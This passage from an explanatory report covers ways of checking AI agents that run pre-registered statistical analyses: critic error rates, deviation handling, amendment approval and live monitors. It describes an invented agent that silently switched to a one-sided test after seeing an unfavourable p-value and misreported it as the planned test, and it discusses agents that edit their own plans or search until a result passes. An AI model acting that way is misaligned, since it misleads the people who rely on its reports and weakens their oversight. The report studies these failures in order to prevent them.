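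The faults should also be independent examples. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, the critic found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the paper treats them as 24 cases and gives a 95% interval of 80% to 99% for the detection rate. A test with 60 faults, five of each of 12 kinds, has a similar weakness. Detection rates can differ greatly between kinds, and a critic that catches all five faults of one kind could still have a miss rate of 45% for that kind.

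### From error rates to a pile of flags

Suppose a company has 200 runs to check, 20 of them with a deviation, and a critic that detects 85% of deviations and wrongly flags 5% of clean runs. The critic would correctly flag 17 runs and wrongly flag nine of the 180 clean ones. About a third of its 26 flags would therefore be false, even though 5% sounds low. The next table compares this critic with others, using Luo and colleagues' overall rates for the first two rows.

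| Critic | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper alone | 47% | 44% | 9 | 80 | 11% |
| Paper, logs and code | 78% | 30% | 16 | 54 | 22% |
| Example in the text | 85% | 5% | 17 | 9 | 65% |
| Same, with fewer false alarms | 85% | 1% | 17 | 2 | 90% |

The critic in the first row is almost useless because 10% of the runs contain a deviation, so selecting runs at random would do about as well.

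The share of true flags also depends on how common deviations are. If only two of the 200 runs had one, the critic with the 85% and 5% rates would produce about two true flags and ten false ones. A company that improves its agents should therefore expect a larger share of the same critic's flags to be false, even though the critic is no worse.

### Dividing the work

Fixed checks should handle everything the contract states exactly, because they take little compute and apply the same rule every time. Critics are more useful for questions that require reading and interpretation. People should settle disputed cases and judge whether the plan itself makes sense.

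| Question about the invented trial | Who should check it |
|---|---|
| Did the agent use the right file, all 2,000 participants and the planned test? | Fixed check |
| Are any participants duplicated, or any scores different from the raw file? | Fixed check |
| Is a required output missing? | Fixed check that has the contract |
| Does a hand-written calculation really carry out Welch's test? | Second program, with a critic to explain any mismatch |
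| Are the values plausible for this score and these patients? | Critic, then a person |
| Does the conclusion suggest more than "no difference shown"? | Critic, then a person |
| Does the agent's reason justify a change of test? | Critic to find the evidence, person to decide |
| Was the planned test a good choice? | Person, before the lock |

The critic should not be able to overrule a failed check. In Dong's system, a failed check blocks the work whatever the critic's verdict. If only the critic objects, a setting determines whether the work is blocked or the objection goes to a person. Waks and Glocker similarly recommend letting critics abstain but not approve claims. Both rules make sense when critics overlook faults that a program can detect.

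A person who reads only the flagged runs won't see the deviations the critic missed. In the example with 200 runs, three deviations remain among the 174 unflagged runs, and reading 30 of those runs at random gives a 44% chance of finding at least one. Planting a few known faults among the regular runs is a quicker way to check that the critic still works, and it also tests the human reviewers. Someone must keep a list of the planted runs and remove them before anyone uses the results.

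## What to do when a deviation is found

After a check or a critic flags a deviation, someone still has to decide what happens to the analysis. Many deviations are harmless and a few improve the analysis, so rejecting every run that contains one would discard sound work. But if disclosing a deviation were enough to have it accepted, the agent could choose a test after seeing the result.

### Five questions

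1. **Is the deviation real?** A person or a fixed check should confirm it from the code and the log, since many of a critic's flags are false.
2. **Did the plan permit it?** The contract's list of permitted adaptations should settle this.
3. **Did the report disclose it?** If not, someone has to correct the report even if the change did no harm, and look harder at the rest of the run.
4. **Does it change the estimate or the verdict?** The way to find out is to run the planned analysis and compare.
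5. **Can someone still run the planned analysis?** Usually they can, because the raw data and the locked script still exist.

| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| The flag is false, or the plan permitted the change | Accept the run |
| The change leaves the estimate and the verdict as they were | Report the planned result, disclose the change and accept the run |
| The change alters the estimate or the verdict, and the planned analysis still works | Report both; the planned analysis gives the verdict and the other is exploratory |
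| The planned analysis can't run, and a person fixed the replacement before anyone saw results | Accept the replacement as an amendment and disclose it |
| The planned analysis can't run, and the agent chose the replacement after seeing results | Relabel the result as exploratory, and rerun the replacement on untouched data if there are any |
| The agent invented data, or nobody can reconstruct what it did | Discard the run and start again from the raw data with the locked script |

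The second row calls for reporting the planned result even though both analyses agree. The agent might have switched tests only because the new one gave a favorable result, and the two tests might have disagreed on other data. Reporting the planned result removes that concern and takes almost no extra work.

The hardest cases are when the planned analysis runs but is unsound, such as a linear regression on the tumour data, which contain extreme points. Claesen and colleagues call strict adherence to a deficient plan bad statistical judgement. *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024) argues that a deviation can make a test more or less severe, and lists violated assumptions and errors in the plan among the situations that may call for one. In these cases, the report should give the results of both the planned and the alternative analysis and explain why the planned one is unreliable.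 If the agent chose the alternative after seeing the data, the result of that analysis still needs to be confirmed on new data.

A standard table makes disclosures easier to judge. In *Best Laid Plans*, Willroth and Atherton (2024) propose one with a row for each deviation, giving its type, reason and timing, the plan's original wording, what the researchers did instead, and the likely effect on a reader's conclusions. A separate part covers decisions the plan left open. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, a protocol for a survey about AI in facial surgery, commits its team to a similar table that also includes the result of the originally planned analysis.

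Willroth and Atherton also asked journal editors how deviations affect their view of a paper, on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The average was 3.3 for deviations that authors disclosed and explained, and 1.3 for those discovered during review. Only 34 of the 170 invited editors are in the results, so the sample may over-represent editors who care about pre-registration, but the gap is large.

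### The one-sided test

In the invented trial, the agent ran a one-sided test and reported p = 0.037 and "lowers symptoms". The log of statistical calls contains `alternative="less"`, so the deviation is real. The contract permits only a logged rerun after a crash, so the one-sided test was not allowed. The agent described it in the report as the planned test, which makes this a silent deviation. The planned test takes less than a second to run and gives p = 0.074, so the verdict changes even though the estimate is still −0.80 points.

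This case belongs in the third row of the table. The trial's verdict is "no difference shown", and the agent or a person must rewrite the conclusion. The one-sided result can appear as exploratory, though it tells the reader nothing new, because its p-value is just half the planned one. The deviation table would have this entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Inferential criteria: a one-sided test replaced a two-sided one |
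| Reason | The agent recorded none before it saw the planned result |
| Timing | After the agent saw p = 0.074 |
| Original wording | "Welch's t-test, two-sided" |
| Change | The agent added `alternative="less"`, which gave p = 0.037 |
| Effect on the reader | The verdict would have been "lowers symptoms"; the planned verdict stands |

Disclosing the switch would have made the agent's report honest, but the verdict would still be "no difference shown". Because the agent did not disclose it, the checker should also look for other undisclosed changes, such as subgroup comparisons. The checker has no reason to discard the data, which the agent left intact.

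If the investigators still believe that the treatment works, they would need a new trial to test it, because the planned test used all 2,000 participants and left no untouched data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.80 points, the new trial would need about 4,900 participants with a two-sided test, or about 3,900 with a one-sided test registered in advance.

### Amendments and who approves them

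An amendment is a change to the plan that someone records before running the affected analysis. How much it weakens the plan depends mostly on what people and agents had seen by then. *Update your preregistration*, from the psychology repository PsychArchives, allows researchers to file a new version with a new time stamp until they have access to the data, and the old version stays on record. Once they have access, they report changes as deviations.

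Projects with agents often need finer distinctions, because data arrive in stages. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) dates every change to its plan and groups the changes by what the team had observed when it made them. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) treats any change made after seeing data as a fork and gives the verdict under both the old and the new choice. Four of the 17 amendments to one of its plans were forks. Reporting both verdicts is a good rule for agents too, because an agent that gets an unfavorable verdict can then add a second one but can't replace the first.

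An early amendment can still lower the quality of a study. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), the team planned to proceed only if at least 95% of its answer key was correct and its scoring program agreed with people at least 95% of the time. The figures were 57% and 70%, so the team dropped both requirements and reported the figures instead. No model had yet seen a test item, so the team could not have made the change to favour a result. But readers should trust the measurements less than if the study had met its original requirements.

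The lead author approved that amendment and stated that the co-authors agreed, though not all of them signed it. With an agent, the record of approval matters more, because the agent may be able to edit the plan. Waks and Glocker's software lets agents draft amendments and waivers, but only a person whose identity it has verified can put them into effect. A confirmation in the chat doesn't count. In a test with 14 unauthorized actions, the software rejected 11, and the test never reached the other three.

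The person who approves an amendment should not know the results. In the invented trial, the data manager could withhold the outcomes from the planner until the plan is final, so that the planner can judge a proposed change on its merits. Once everyone who can approve an amendment has seen p = 0.074, it is too late to amend the main test, and any new analysis is exploratory.

Waks and Glocker freeze the rules for adapting rather than each step, because asking for approval at every step would slow a long project. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) has a strict version of such a rule. The team may make a change without a new registration only if it leaves the requests to the models, the reading and scoring of replies, and the order of calls exactly as they were. Each such change also needs a written note and a dry run that reproduces the recorded hashes.

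After seeing the outputs, the team found that even in that plan, the list of two cases under one rule was incomplete. A claim about one model failed under the general rule but was inconclusive under the narrower reading. The team applied the general rule and reported the totals under both readings. An agent that meets a similar ambiguity should do the same, or stop and ask.

### Stopping the agent during the run

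An audit after the run can record a violation but can't prevent it, so Siow and colleagues built a live version of RIDAR, their critic for research-integrity violations. A monitoring agent reads the transcript as it grows and reports each violation once there is enough evidence. A supervising program passes these reports to the working agent at the next opportunity. When the working agent tries to finish, the program keeps the session open until the monitor has reviewed the remaining steps, and the working agent can then correct its files.

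The team reran 20 tasks with the monitor, using three combinations of model and agent software, and compared each of the 60 runs with an earlier run that had no monitor. The average number of violations left at the end of a run fell 36.8%, from 14.9 to 9.4. Three of the 14 violation types accounted for 198 of the total drop of 328: wrong citation details, citations that don't support the claim, and descriptions of the work that contradict the record. An agent can fix all three by editing text.

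To find out why violations persisted, the team examined the eight pairs in which the monitored run ended with more violations than the other. Of the 67 violations in those runs, the monitor missed 57 (85.1%). In seven other cases, time ran out before the feedback arrived, and in three the agent made an incomplete repair. Some of the missed violations could be detected only from the complete transcript, for instance when a sentence in the final report contradicted a record from hundreds of lines earlier. The live monitor also lacks the second agent that checks the first one's work in an ordinary audit. These eight pairs are the monitor's worst cases, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. The same rubric was used for the feedback and the final count, which may make the monitor look more effective than it is.

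For a pre-registered analysis, the most useful time to stop a run is before the agent reads the outcomes. After that, a monitor can still get the agent to correct a sentence, but the p-values the agent has seen may influence its later choices.

### When intervention does harm

Interrupting an agent can also spoil a run that would have succeeded. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic to predict whether an agent would fail. If the predicted chance of failure was above 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. The critic looked excellent beforehand, with an AUROC of 0.94, meaning it rated a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success 94% of the time.

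On a set of questions that require combining several facts, the critic's interventions cut the success rate of one model, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to 38%, while GLM-4.7 stayed at 70% with the best form of intervention. Qwen-3-8B's success rate fell from 57% to 51% when the critic intervened, and to 49% when the model was interrupted at random just as often, so most of the harm came from the interruptions themselves. Nearly all of the harm occurred in the first two steps, when the agent was already on course for the right answer.

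The net effect depends on three rates. If p is the share of runs that would fail without intervention, r the share of those that intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it spoils, then

change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d.

Intervention helps only if p, the agent's failure rate without it, is greater than d/(r + d), where r is the share of failures it rescues and d is the share of successes it spoils. In a pilot with 50 simulated household tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the time, and intervention rescued 12% of the failures and spoiled 56% of the successes. The failure rate was above the threshold of 0.56/0.68, or about 82%, so intervention should have helped slightly. In the full test, it helped by up to 2.8 percentage points.

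Most analyses by a good agent contain no deviation, so a monitor's feedback can spoil more analyses than it repairs. If 10% of runs would contain a deviation and feedback repaired half of them, it would have to spoil fewer than about 5.6% of the sound runs to help overall. Vasudev and colleagues studied a small critic on tasks unlike statistics, so their rates don't carry over, but anyone can estimate the rates of deviation, repair and spoiling in a pilot. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) adds that runs with and without feedback should get the same number of attempts, since a retry sometimes succeeds by luck. A monitor may also look accurate mainly because it recognizes hard tasks, a problem that *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) addresses by comparing successes and failures on the same task.

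When intervention spoils more runs than it rescues, Vasudev and colleagues recommend the safer alternative of letting several runs finish and selecting the best. This is poor advice for a statistical analysis if the selector can see the results, because the selection is then a specification search. A selector that sees only whether each run followed the contract would be acceptable.

Letting fixed checks stop the run is sensible, because a wrong hash or the loss of half the rows is a good reason to stop at once, and these checks rarely interrupt a sound run. A critic's doubts about the agent's reasoning can usually wait for the audit.

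### Feedback without a search for a pass

Feedback can also teach an agent to keep trying until it passes. The risk is greater when the feedback says that the result was not significant, because the agent can then try another outcome, then a subgroup, then a different covariate, until one of them passes by chance. Feedback such as "The contract requires a two-sided test" has only one correct response.

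CONFIRM, the brain-imaging system, shows the model which gates a claim failed but limits what the model can gain by trying again. The original claim stays withheld regardless of later results, and the model gets at most three rounds of five revised plans each. Revisions can't change the expected direction, so a switch like the one in the invented trial would fail. Revisions that pass the correction for multiple tests, which grows as tests are added, are then tested on holdout data. The system opens that data only after fixing the plan and the final count of tests.

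Wei and colleagues tried this on 215 claims that CONFIRM had withheld, and compared its diagnosis with two simpler kinds of feedback. GPT-5.5 wrote all the revisions.

| Feedback to the model | Model calls | Revisions tested | Passed on the searched data | Claims with a passing revision | Holdout tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the claim failed | 765 | 3,073 | 49 | 9% | 7% |
| The model's own critique | 1,301 | 2,161 | 54 | 11% | 9% |
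| CONFIRM's diagnosis | 653 | 2,971 | 70 | 11% | 17% |

The diagnosis produced more passing revisions with fewer calls, but it did not rescue a larger share of claims than the model's own critique. Its 70 successes came from only about 24 claims, so many were variations on one another. Most importantly, even with the best feedback, about five in six of the revisions that reached the holdout data failed there (last column), after passing every gate and a correction for an average of about 14 revisions per claim.

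A revision that fails on holdout data is not necessarily false, because some of the holdout samples were small. Only 25% of the claims that CONFIRM had confirmed at the first attempt passed every gate again on holdout data, and the rest failed most often for lack of power. Of the claims it had withheld, 3% passed every gate on holdout data. A revision that survives the search is therefore more credible than the average withheld claim, but it is still a weak basis for a confirmed finding until it passes on new data.

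The team also gave the model up to ten rounds of ten revisions to rescue each of the benchmark's 150 deliberately flawed claims. None of the 10,716 revisions tested passed, even provisionally. This is some evidence that repeated revision doesn't get flawed claims through the gates, although the team had designed the flaws to violate them. Because the correction grows with each revision, a claim that began with one test needs p ≤ 0.0007 after 70 revisions, which would rule out many real effects too. A real effect has a better chance of passing if the search is short and starts from a specific diagnosis.
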